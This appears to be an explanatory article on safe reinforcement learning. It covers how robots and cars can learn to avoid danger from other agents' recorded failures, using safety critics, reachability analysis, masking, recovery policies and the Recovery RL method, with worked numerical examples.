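# Learning danger from other agents' failures in reinforcement learning

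## What it means to learn danger from another agent's failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent normally learns what is dangerous by experiencing it. Some researchers try to avoid this by training agents on records of another agent's failures. The *source agent* is the human or machine whose failures were recorded, and the *learner* is the agent that should avoid those failures without ever experiencing them. Some of the knowledge is usually lost in the transfer, and what the learner does pick up can make it too cautious, so that it treats safe actions as dangerous and does its job worse.

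### The basic vocabulary: a robot near a stairwell

Suppose a small wheeled robot on the upper floor of an office building has to reach its charging dock, and the shortest route runs along the edge of an open stairwell. The robot's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command to the wheels, such as moving forward one tile. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number set by the designer. Here the reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until the robot reaches the dock or falls down the stairs.

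Rewards can lie many moves ahead, so the robot needs an estimate of how good its present state is in the long run. A *value function* supplies one. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$ it gives the total reward that the robot can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next move, $r_2$ the reward for the move after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the same expectation for a robot that first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

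With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe detour around the stairwell has a value of $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, because it takes seven moves. The short way takes three moves, and the robot has a 10% chance of slipping over the edge on each of the first two. Its value is the discount for delay, 0.81, times the chance of surviving both risky moves, also 0.81, which is about 0.66. Because the short way has the higher value, a robot that maximises this reward perfectly will drive along the edge and fall down the stairs in 19 runs out of 100.

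### Why trial and error is a poor teacher of danger

The learning in that example worked as it should. A fall ends the episode, and the robot loses only the reward it would have collected at the dock. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) call such endings "non-descriptive terminal conditions", meaning that the agent dies without getting any feedback that dying was bad.

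The obvious repair is a penalty. With a reward of −1 for falling, the value of the short way drops to about 0.48 and the detour wins. But the designer has to think of falls in advance, and the robot still has to fall before its estimates reflect the penalty, probably several times, since at odds of one in ten it can pass the edge safely for quite a while. A badly placed penalty can even make things worse. Suppose the designer charges the robot 0.2 for every move, to hurry it along. For a robot at the edge of the stairwell and ten moves from the dock, driving to the dock is now worth about −0.92 and dropping straight down the stairs −0.2. (Sanchez and colleagues saw a constant penalty have this effect on one of the methods they compared.)

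A robot's fall in a simulator uses only a little computing time, but a real fall may destroy the robot or injure someone on the stairs below. Reinforcement learning usually gathers experience by running the latest version of the policy, so the early versions, which are the worst, also have to act in the world. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from existing data, that this is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving and health care. They rule out letting a half-trained policy treat a patient.

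### Whose failures, and in what form they travel

Some agent has to visit the unsafe states, but it need not be the learner, and it need not do so where a failure causes harm. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) lists several possible sources of this experience: a robot that practises with a human present, a robot that moves slowly, a simulation, or existing records of incidents such as car accidents. The source agent can thus be an earlier policy on the same machine, another robot, a human driver or a simulated copy of the learner. People also learn danger from others. In the experiment in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (Mueller, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 89 participants only watched someone else have an unpleasant experience, yet about half of them at first took a longer route to avoid the thing that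 had signalled it. *Conspecific interactions predict social transmission of fear in female rats* (Seese, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) describes how some rats pick up fears from other rats, and Sanchez and colleagues model their method on this kind of social learning.

The knowledge can be passed on as raw *failure records*, which are logged sequences of states and actions that end in a failure or come close to one. For the stairwell, that might be the last ten seconds of camera images and wheel commands before a fall. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 recorded robot runs that cover diverse failures across 85 manipulation tasks. For 29,500 of them, annotations mark when the failure happened, its type, its outcome and whether the robot recovered. Raw records are bulky, and someone still has to train a model on them. But they don't commit anyone to an interpretation, so an engineer with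 a different robot or a stricter definition of failure can relabel the same ten seconds.

Someone can also do the training first and pass on the result, such as a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates how likely a failure is after a given action in a given state. For "one tile forward" at the top of the stairs, it should return a number near 1. The new robot can keep its own policy and goals and check the critic's estimate before it moves. It also inherits the critic's mistakes and has little chance of finding them without the records.

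The most complete way to pass on what a robot has learned is to copy its updated policy weights, the numbers inside the neural network that chooses its actions. The second robot then turns away from the stairwell exactly as the first one has learned to, and a software update can spread this behaviour to thousands of machines overnight. But this only works if the receiving machine has the same network, and sensors and a body close enough to the original's. Copying the weights also transfers all of the first robot's other behaviour, including any that is unwanted.

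### To another robot, another task, another body

Transfer is easiest between agents of the same kind, such as from one robot to a second of the same model, heading for the same dock on the same floor. The edge of the stairwell is in the same place, and the same commands have nearly the same effects. Worn wheels or a slightly different camera angle can still matter, and so can a different policy, which may bring the second robot to the stairwell from a side the first one never used.

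In transfer to another task, the agent's body stays the same but its goal changes. The same robot now has to deliver parcels to people who wait at the top of the stairs. A fall is as bad as before, but a robot that has learned to stay three tiles away from the stairwell can no longer do its job. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their method for this situation, in which the definition of an unsafe state stays the same while the reward changes. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of danger will carry over to the new task. In its experiments, learners imitated either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but on new tasks learners had considerably more trouble when the teacher was the safe one. The proposed explanation is that what counts as safe execution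 depends on the task in a complicated way, as it does for the delivery robot.

Transfer to another *embodiment* changes the body: its shape, joints, sensors and dynamics. A wider robot loses its balance a tile earlier. A legged robot can walk down the stairs, so most of the recorded danger is a false alarm for it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, argue that robots can largely share the reasoning, such as noticing an obstacle and recognising that they should avoid it, but that the movements needed to do so differ between bodies. Two robot arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows swing through different parts of the room, so a command that is safe for one arm can make the other hit something.

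Real projects mix these cases. When a self-driving car learns from a human driver's crash, the driver is a different kind of agent, was often in a different vehicle, and perhaps had a different goal.

### Coverage and distribution shift

Whether any of these transfers works depends on the records' coverage and on distribution shift. *Coverage* is how much of what the learner will meet, in both states and actions, the records include. If every recorded fall happened on the north side of the stairwell and the learner comes from the south, the records don't cover its approach. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) defines it by comparing how often the policy that produced the data reached each state and took each action there with how often the learned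 policy does.

The two problems often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Suppose that nearly all the records come from fast robots and the learner is slow. If the data include even a few slow approaches, an engineer can give them more weight in training. Weighting cannot help with the south side, because the data contain no records from there. Levine and colleagues make the same point about rewards, noting that an algorithm that cannot explore may never discover a high-reward region missing from its data. Likewise, a learner cannot recognize an unrecorded hazard from the data unless it resembles a recorded one.

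Some distribution shift is unavoidable because the learner is supposed to behave differently from the source agent. A record of a fall shows what happened when the robot kept going, but the learner needs to know what would have happened if the robot had turned. Levine and colleagues stress that this kind of "what if" question cannot be answered directly from the data. If the learner does turn at the last moment, it may end up half over the edge at an odd angle, in a state that appears in none of the source agents' records.

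Levine and colleagues also show mathematically how serious this problem can be. Suppose a learner copies correct actions from a fixed dataset and, in situations like those in the data, errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of an episode of $H$ steps. The best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If the learner instead acts and an expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches, then with the same error rate on those states, the guarantee improves to $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this reduces the number of mistakes per episode from 10 to 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The guarantees differ because one wrong move can take the first learner into situations unlike those in the data, where the low error rate no longer holds and one mistake leads to another. These are worst cases, and many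 learners will do better. However, the remedy requires the learner to make mistakes itself, which is what the records were meant to prevent in dangerous places such as the top of a staircase.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a benefit of pessimism, which here means assigning lower value to whatever the data leave uncertain. With pessimism, the records need to cover only the part of the world that the target policy can reach. A pessimistic robot treats unfamiliar places as if they had stairs in them. It falls less often, but it also refuses to enter a safe corridor that no source agent used. A robot that treats unfamiliar places as safe raises fewer false alarms but falls more often. The trade-off between failures and false alarms depends largely on this choice, and better coverage is the main way to ease it.

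Robotics datasets cover failures poorly, partly by choice. Most lean heavily towards successful expert demonstrations, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), and their makers often discard failed and nearly failed runs or label them only coarsely. Another survey, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), adds that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain the states in which a robot needs to recover. Where real failures are too expensive or dangerous to collect, researchers can generate some by disturbing a successful run inside a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action. The model's accuracy limits how realistic these failures are.

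### The arithmetic of pooling

For rare hazards, the simplest way to get better coverage is to collect from many agents at once. Suppose that a car meets a certain hazard once in 10 million miles, perhaps an unusual arrangement of barriers at a road works. A single car that drives 50,000 miles a year will meet it on average once in

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 200 \text{ years.}$$

If a road hazard occurs once every 10 million miles, a car that learns only from its own experience will almost certainly not have learned about it before meeting it, because no car lasts that long. A fleet of 4,000 cars that drives 200 million miles a year would meet the hazard 20 times, or about once every 18 days. If the encounters fall at random, the chance that the whole fleet goes a month without one is roughly one in five.

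Fleets of this size exist. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Waymo reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. That is about 50 million miles in a quarter, or roughly 50,000 miles per car per year. DiMauro reports that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At the same mileage per car, that fleet would meet the hazard about every four days.

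But the fleet learns from an encounter only if the car saves the right stretch of data and someone notices that it matters. One example may also be too few. If training needs 50, the fleet of 4,000 takes two and a half years to collect them and the fleet of 20,000 takes six months, and until then every car meets the hazard unprepared. The calculation also assumes that hazards are spread evenly over the miles driven, but many are not. For example, 20,000 cars in a desert city would record almost nothing about ice.

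## Training a safety critic on recorded failures

To train a safety critic, you need only the state, the action, the next state, and whether a failure had happened at each step of the source agent's history. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, pretrain their critic on these records, which don't have to show anyone doing the task well. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. The researchers normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. With fewer, performance dropped sharply.

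### Choosing the failure mark

The simplest label is a single bit, 1 if the robot has failed and 0 if it hasn't. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose it because it is easier to supply than a graded cost. People can see that a robot has fallen over even if they couldn't have specified beforehand which movements lead to a fall. But a record of 500 steps that ends in a crash then contains 499 zeros, and the labels don't distinguish steps where the robot nearly failed from steps where it was well clear of danger.

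The distance to the nearest obstacle is informative at every step but can mislead, because a robot that is very close to a wall and moving away is in less danger than one a little further off and heading straight for it. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) therefore uses both a collision bit and a graded cost. The cost rises when the robot is near an obstacle and when it moves towards one. It also includes a look-ahead term, which measures how much of the next few steps the robot spent inside a warning zone. Because this term depends on later steps, an engineer can compute it only from a finished record.

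Using distances also requires knowing where the obstacles are. A simulator provides their positions, but a camera recording doesn't, and some failures have no natural distance to measure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, study tasks such as pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They label each moment −1 for failure or 1 for no failure, and train a classifier to tell the two apart from images.

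People can also mark records by hand. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic for a simulated car that had to cross a maze with traps. They marked each record safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap, and used only 1,000 records because marking is expensive. The car then failed much less often while it learned the task. They also tried a graded signal in the same maze. The car starts with 25 points of health, loses one for each step in a trap and dies at zero. A penalty for each lost point gives a warning at least 24 steps earlier than a signal that records only the death.

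### How one crash label spreads backwards

Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues define the critic by the same equation:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $I(s)$ is the failure mark of state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In a failure state, the second term is zero and the risk is 1. In every other state, the risk is the average risk of the next state and action, slightly reduced by the discount.

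Suppose a recorded car crashes at step 100, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the critic initially returns 0 everywhere. The first pass over the record sets the risk of the crash state to 1. The second pass gives the action at step 99 a risk of 0.9, because it led to a state with risk 1. The third gives the action at step 98 a risk of 0.81. Eventually the action ten steps before the crash has a risk of 0.35, although its own failure mark is 0. Other records that pass through the same states and end safely lower the averages. Real critics are neural networks trained on shuffled batches, so risk spreads backward in a less orderly way, but the targets are the same. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a plain classifier of the failure marks would cover only a single time step.

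The discount determines how far back the label reaches, so a risk threshold means little until one knows the discount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risk of a certain crash falls below 0.1 once the crash is 22 steps away. If the car makes ten decisions per second and its engineers allow any action with a risk under 0.1, they are allowing actions that will certainly end in a crash 2.2 seconds later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happens at 230 steps, or 23 seconds. With $\gamma = 1$, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out, $Q$ is the probability of a failure at any time in the future. That is the cleanest definition, but a car that drives for long enough will almost certainly crash some day, so over a long horizon nearly every action would look equally bad.

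Failures are also rare in most data, so a critic that returned 0 for everything would be right nearly all the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) handles this by keeping safe and unsafe records in separate stores and drawing from both in a controlled ratio. Otherwise, failures would make up a shrinking share of the training data as the policy improved.

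### Risk depends on who acts next

The main difficulty in learning danger from another agent's records is choosing $a'$, the next action in the equation.

Consider an action that takes a car into state B, perhaps a short gap behind a slowing lorry. In B the driver either brakes, which is safe, or continues and crashes. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver continues. With $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing has a risk of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and braking has a risk of 0. The average risk in B is therefore $0.9p$, and one step earlier the risk of entering B is

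$$Q(\text{enter B}) = 0.9 \times 0.9p = 0.81p.$$

For a reckless source agent with $p = 0.8$, that is 0.648. For a careful learner with $p = 0.05$, it is 0.0405. If the threshold is 0.1, a critic trained on the reckless agent's behaviour rules out a state that the learner could handle easily. The critic's estimate is correct for the reckless agent but is a false alarm for the learner.

The critic can also underestimate risk, which is worse. If the records come from the careful driver and the learner is a half-trained policy that continues 80% of the time, the critic returns 0.0405 for an action whose real risk is 0.648.

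Pooling records from many agents doesn't remove this problem. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the data include a random, unsafe policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because of the risky actions that followed it. In the example, the threshold corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.12. If the two drivers' records are mixed, the critic rules out B for everyone once the reckless driver accounts for more than about a tenth of the visits to B.

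Engineers still need the reckless records, because a competent policy seldom gets near danger. So Chen and Nan mix in random behaviour and behaviour that seeks collisions. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various spots and steered it at the nearest obstacle. Such records are excellent for locating obstacles, but $p$ is close to 1 in a staged crash, so they are a poor guide to what a sensible learner would do next.

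### Computing the risk for the learner's own policy

The next action in the equation can come from the current policy instead of the record, which is how Thananjeyan and colleagues choose it. The reckless driver's records contain the outcomes of entering B, of continuing and, from one visit in five, of braking. Using the learner's own $p$ of 0.05 then gives 0.0405, even though every record came from the reckless driver.

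Srinivasan and colleagues go further and estimate the risk of a policy that the critic itself constrains by removing every action whose risk is above the threshold. Continuing in B has a risk of 0.9, so the constrained policy never does it. Then $p$ is 0, and entering B has no risk, even for a learner that would otherwise be reckless. Chen and Nan do something similar while their system is running, by computing the training target from the action the robot would carry out after the safety check.

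These estimates hold only for one policy under one constraint, so they become out of date if the learner's policy changes or someone switches the filter off. Recomputing them requires the original records, so a team that has received only a finished critic can only use the source agent's $p$. The estimates are also circular, because the critic determines which actions remain and those actions determine its estimates. Early in training, both can be wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by repeatedly collecting fresh episodes with the constrained policy, in a setting where failures are tolerable. A learner that has only a fixed dataset can't collect new episodes.

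Another way to get rid of $p$ is to estimate the risk of a whole manoeuvre instead of a single action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses *options*, which are fixed behaviours that an agent carries out to the end, such as driving to the next junction. "Enter B and brake" would then have a risk of 0 and "enter B and continue" a risk of 0.81, whoever chooses between them. Records from any agent that uses the same options can therefore train the critic. In a simulated town, a critic pretrained on such records kept safety violations near zero on the larger of two maps. When the critic instead learned alongside the policy, the learner still committed 87% fewer violations than it did with no safety check.

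Besides a log of failures, the method relies on options that the researchers defined by hand, and it assumes correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. An option's rating covers only what happens before the option ends, so a manoeuvre that avoids harm but leaves the agent in a hopeless position still counts as safe.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Even with the right policy in the equation, the critic has to estimate the risk of actions that the source agents rarely or never took. Bharadhwaj and colleagues make it err on the high side there. Their training procedure minimises the usual error plus an extra term:

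$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Minimising the first part lowers the estimated risk of actions in the records. The second part has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. The two effects cancel if the policy chooses an action exactly as often as it appears in the data, but only the increase remains if the action is missing from the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

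In five simulated tasks, including one where a four-legged robot learns to walk, this reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. Some failures still occurred even when the permitted probability of failure was set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Stricter limits also slowed learning. If the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes the check and the robot stops. To avoid this, Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the policy propose up to 100 actions and, if none passes, take the one with the lowest estimated risk.

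The cost can be much higher when the records come from somebody else. If the critic is a simple lookup table, minimising the combined objective raises the estimate for an action by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\pi - \beta}{\beta},$$

where $\pi$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities with which the learner and the source agent take that action. In state B the careful learner brakes 95% of the time and the reckless driver only 20%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimated risk of *braking* rises from 0 to about 0.19. The risk of entering B then comes out at about 0.20, twice the threshold, although the learner's true figure is 0.0405. The extra term penalises the learner for being different from the source agent, and here the difference is that it drives better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance for weights from 0.05 to 5, but most of their data came from the learner itself, so $\pi$ and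 $\beta$ were never far apart.

A milder form of caution is to train several critics and compare their estimates, which tend to differ where data are scarce. The receding-horizon method does this and gives the most weight to the most pessimistic estimates. It doesn't penalise braking merely because the source agent seldom braked, provided that the records contain enough examples for the estimates to agree.

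### Assuming the best possible response

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, removes the source agent's habits from the calculation altogether. It asks whether a failure is still avoidable:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\,\right\}$$

The function $h$ is a safety margin, such as the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and is negative in a failure. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will have from state $s$ onward if it acts as safely as possible. Tabbara and colleagues, who use this version, describe the states with negative $V$ as those from which every policy leads to failure.

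Let the margin be 6 metres in state B, 2 metres if the driver brakes, and −1 in the crash. Then

$$V(B) = \min\{6,\ \max(2, -1)\} = 2.$$

B counts as safe, and $p$ does not affect the answer. The answer is the same whether the records came from the reckless driver or the careful one, as long as they include both braking and continuing. This is very attractive for transfer between agents.

But the learner may not respond optimally. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the states a given policy can keep safe are always among those the best policy could keep safe. State B is in the larger set for every agent, yet a learner with $p = 0.8$ that drives into it will still crash four times out of five. A reachability critic is therefore safe to use only if something, such as a recovery policy that takes over, makes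 the learner brake when it has to.

The equation also needs a change before a critic can learn it. Imagine a parked car with a margin of 5 metres that can only stay where it is. The equation becomes $V = \min\{5, V\}$, and every number up to 5 satisfies it. If the critic happens to start at −3, no amount of training will correct it. Fisac and colleagues fixed this in 2019 by adding a discount, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets as the probability that the episode continues:

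$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\,\right\}$$

For the parked car, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update moves the value from −3 to −2.2, and further updates bring it to the correct value of 5. In general, the error after each update is at most $\gamma$ times the error before it.

The discount can also introduce errors, however. Suppose a car on ice is 12 metres from a wall and will hit it at the next time step whatever the driver does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.3$, which is positive, so the car is wrongly classed as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.87, which has the right sign. Because of such errors, and because a neural network only approximates the solution, *FAITH* (2026) describes its critic of this kind as a practical safety estimate and not a formal certificate. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability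 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that good estimates need many samples, which are hard to get when the number of attempts is limited.

### How gaps in the records make a critic confidently wrong

A neural network returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, with no indication that the number may be unreliable. If all the records of braking in state B come from dry roads, the critic may well return a risk near 0 for braking on ice. The equation then carries this estimate back to earlier steps, just as it carries back a crash label. For the careful learner, the estimated risk of entering B on ice is still 0.0405, but the true risk is 0.81 if the car crashes whether or not it brakes.

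The reachability version is especially vulnerable because it takes a maximum over actions, so a state counts as safe if even one action appears to lead out of danger. If there are twenty possible manoeuvres and most are absent from the records, the critic only has to overrate the safety of one for a dangerous state to count as safe.

Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the data included no runs in which the car entered one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped out to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions would learn that driving in is harmless. The researchers add that such errors can make a filter miss even hazards that are in the data.

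*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that training data collected only by a policy that tries to stay safe also leave gaps, because they contain very few of the actions a robot needs for its job. In its example, the robot has to move a bag, but the safety policy may never grasp it. A critic trained on these data gives good estimates of how far the safety policy can get from a failure but poor estimates for dragging the bag along the table, which is the kind of action it will have to assess in use.

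Srinivasan and colleagues' safety guarantee rests on the assumption that the training data cover every state and action the learner will meet. They list what to do about unfamiliar inputs as an open problem. Seo and colleagues' answer is to treat unfamiliarity as a failure in its own right. They train several models to predict the next state and measure how much they disagree, leaving out disagreement that is due to ordinary randomness. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, the state counts as failed:

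$$\tilde h = \min\left\{\,h,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\right\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. Because the reachability equation uses this margin, the policy steers away from unfamiliar situations well before it reaches them, as it does from known hazards.

The limit has to balance false alarms against missed hazards. Seo and colleagues used held-out records from the same source as the training data to set it so that a specified share of familiar steps passes. This controls false alarms on familiar steps, but it can't establish how many unfamiliar hazards the limit will catch, because the held-out records contain no examples of them.

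## Using the safety critic to restrain a new learner

A safety critic only returns a number, and an engineer has to decide how the learner's control software uses it. Suppose a new robot at the top of the stairs proposes to move one tile forward, and the critic estimates the risk at 0.6. The software can reject the move and require another, give control to a different policy for a few steps, or allow the move but reduce the robot's reward.

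### Masking, recovery and penalties

*Masking* removes every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold and lets the learner choose among the rest. If the robot has only four possible moves, the software can check each one. Steering angles are continuous, so the software instead samples actions from the learner's policy until one passes, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. Masking needs no second policy and changes the learner's behaviour as little as possible. But a half-trained policy at the top of the stairs may propose nothing that passes, and a move that does pass may leave the robot just as close to the edge.

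A *recovery policy* takes over when the estimated risk is too high and steers the agent back to safer states. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, prefer this because a filter alone has to find another acceptable action, whereas a recovery policy moves the agent away from danger. The drawback is that someone has to train it for the situations in which mistakes do serious harm. To train a robot to plug in a USB connector, Shithil and Liu first needed people to demonstrate 200 times, by remote control, how to get back from a near-failure.

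A *penalty* leaves the learner in control but subtracts from its reward either a multiple $\lambda$ of the estimated risk or a fixed amount per failure. The learner's own policy becomes cautious, so the trained robot can work without the critic. However, the robot still takes risky actions during training, and $\lambda$ is hard to choose. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a fixed penalty for each violation, the best value was 20 in one simulated task and 3,000 in another.

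Shithil and Liu's results favour recovery over penalties, but not in every task. In three hours of practice on the USB task, their robot had about 50 unsafe events with no restraint, 37 with a penalty, and 35 with a recovery policy triggered by a conventional safety critic. The difference between the last two is too small to show which method is better. In two simulated tasks, the recovery policy led to fewer unsafe events than the penalty, with 220 compared with 281 in one task and 358 compared with 410 in the other.

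### Choosing the threshold

Masking and recovery both need a risk threshold above which the software intervenes. Lowering the threshold prevents more failures but also interrupts more safe behaviour. In conditions like those in its training data, Shithil and Liu's own critic flagged 82% of the USB runs that failed and 14% of those that didn't. If 5 runs in 100 would end in failure, a critic with these rates would catch about four of them and interrupt about 13 runs that were going well. About three in four of its alarms would be false, even though it would judge most runs correctly.

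When the researchers also put unfamiliar objects near the robot and rearranged the cables, the critic caught only 57% of the failing runs and raised false alarms in 9% of the others. In effect, it became more lenient in the less familiar setting, where it should have been stricter.

False alarms are especially harmful to a learner because it gets no experience of a blocked action. If the only route to the charging dock runs past the stairwell and the threshold blocks actions near the edge, the robot never gets the reward it could use to learn the route.

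Shithil and Liu set their thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs that they had kept out of training. They chose the values that best separated safe from unsafe actions, rejecting any that allowed or blocked nearly every action. Moving the thresholds up or down by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% in each of three tasks. This suggests that a somewhat stricter threshold wouldn't hold back progress much, but it doesn't show how many more failures a looser one would allow. Setting the thresholds also requires 50 failures beyond those used for training.

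### How Recovery RL works

Several later systems build on Recovery RL, in which Thananjeyan and colleagues use the recorded violations to train both the critic and a recovery policy before the new learner starts acting. The recovery policy's only aim is to lower the critic's estimate. In one version, it is a network that directly outputs a low-risk action. In the other, the software learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to plan the sequence of actions with the least total risk.

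A separate *task policy* then starts to practise, and it learns only from the task's reward. At each step it proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the software applies a simple rule with a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action. The critic estimates the risk for the two policies acting together, so it rates a move as less dangerous if the recovery policy can still rescue the robot afterward. The critic and the recovery policy both keep learning from the new experience.

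Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this in six simulated tasks. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles, and in one of these it had only camera images as input. The other two were the block-pulling task and a version of it with a second arm moving through the workspace. They also tested it on a real surgical robot, which had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

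| Task | Recorded steps | Steps in violation | Warning before a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 steps |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 steps |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 4 steps |
| Block extraction, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 6 steps |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 5 steps |

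The warnings in the last column follow from the discount and threshold that the researchers chose for the version without planning, which were 0.5 and 0.15 in the maze. With these values, a collision that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.25 two steps ahead and 0.125 three steps ahead, so the recovery policy takes over only two steps before it. That is enough warning only if the robot can stop or turn within two steps.

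The researchers caused the recorded violations on purpose, by steering agents into obstacles and by adding random noise to the arm's commands once it was close enough to knock a block over. Recovery RL thus moves many of the failures to an earlier stage, where a person can supervise them. This is useful when staged collisions do little damage, as with plastic obstacles, but impractical for failures like falling down a staircase several hundred times.

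### What Recovery RL achieved

To compare methods, Thananjeyan and colleagues divided successes by violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the surgical robot. (The project page of Thananjeyan and colleagues gives larger figures, 2 to 80 times and 12 times.)

The simulated comparison is informative because four of the five other safety methods used the same pretrained critic. Unlike Recovery RL, these four used it to adjust the training of a single policy, and one also masked risky actions. They often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations. The fifth method, a fixed penalty for each violation, used neither the critic nor the records. On the surgical robot, Recovery RL was compared with only two other methods, one of which did not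 account for safety.

The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A method with 300 successes and no violations scores 301, and a single violation cuts that to about 150. The ratio also leaves out the staged violations. This is fair when comparing methods that shared the records, but it overstates the benefit to a robot owner over ordinary trial and error.

When Recovery RL failed in the block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of cases. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure, in some cases perhaps because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. That would suit the block task but not the surgical robot, where the recovery policy wasn't in control at any of the violations,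 so a better one would not have helped either.

The team also removed parts of the system in the block task. The system did far worse without pretraining on the recorded violations. Performance fell much less when they froze the critic and recovery policy after pretraining. Most of the useful knowledge of danger therefore came from the records, not from the learner's own experience. However, the records came from the same simulated arm and blocks, so the critic and recovery policy didn't have to generalize much.

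### Which action the learner should remember

Recovery can keep the task policy from learning to avoid dangerous actions. Suppose the task policy proposes "forward" at the top of the stairs and the recovery policy backs away instead. If the software stores this as "backward, no reward", the task policy gets no information about "forward" and may keep proposing it indefinitely.

Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the step. They store the proposed action together with the actual result, as if "forward" had moved the robot back. For the task policy, the edge of the stairwell then works like a wall that pushes the robot away, so the policy learns to look for another route. According to their project page, the agent in the maze first bounces back and forth as it repeatedly heads for the walls, but late in training it reaches the goal with hardly any interventions. Without relabelling,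 the learner in the block task rarely succeeded.

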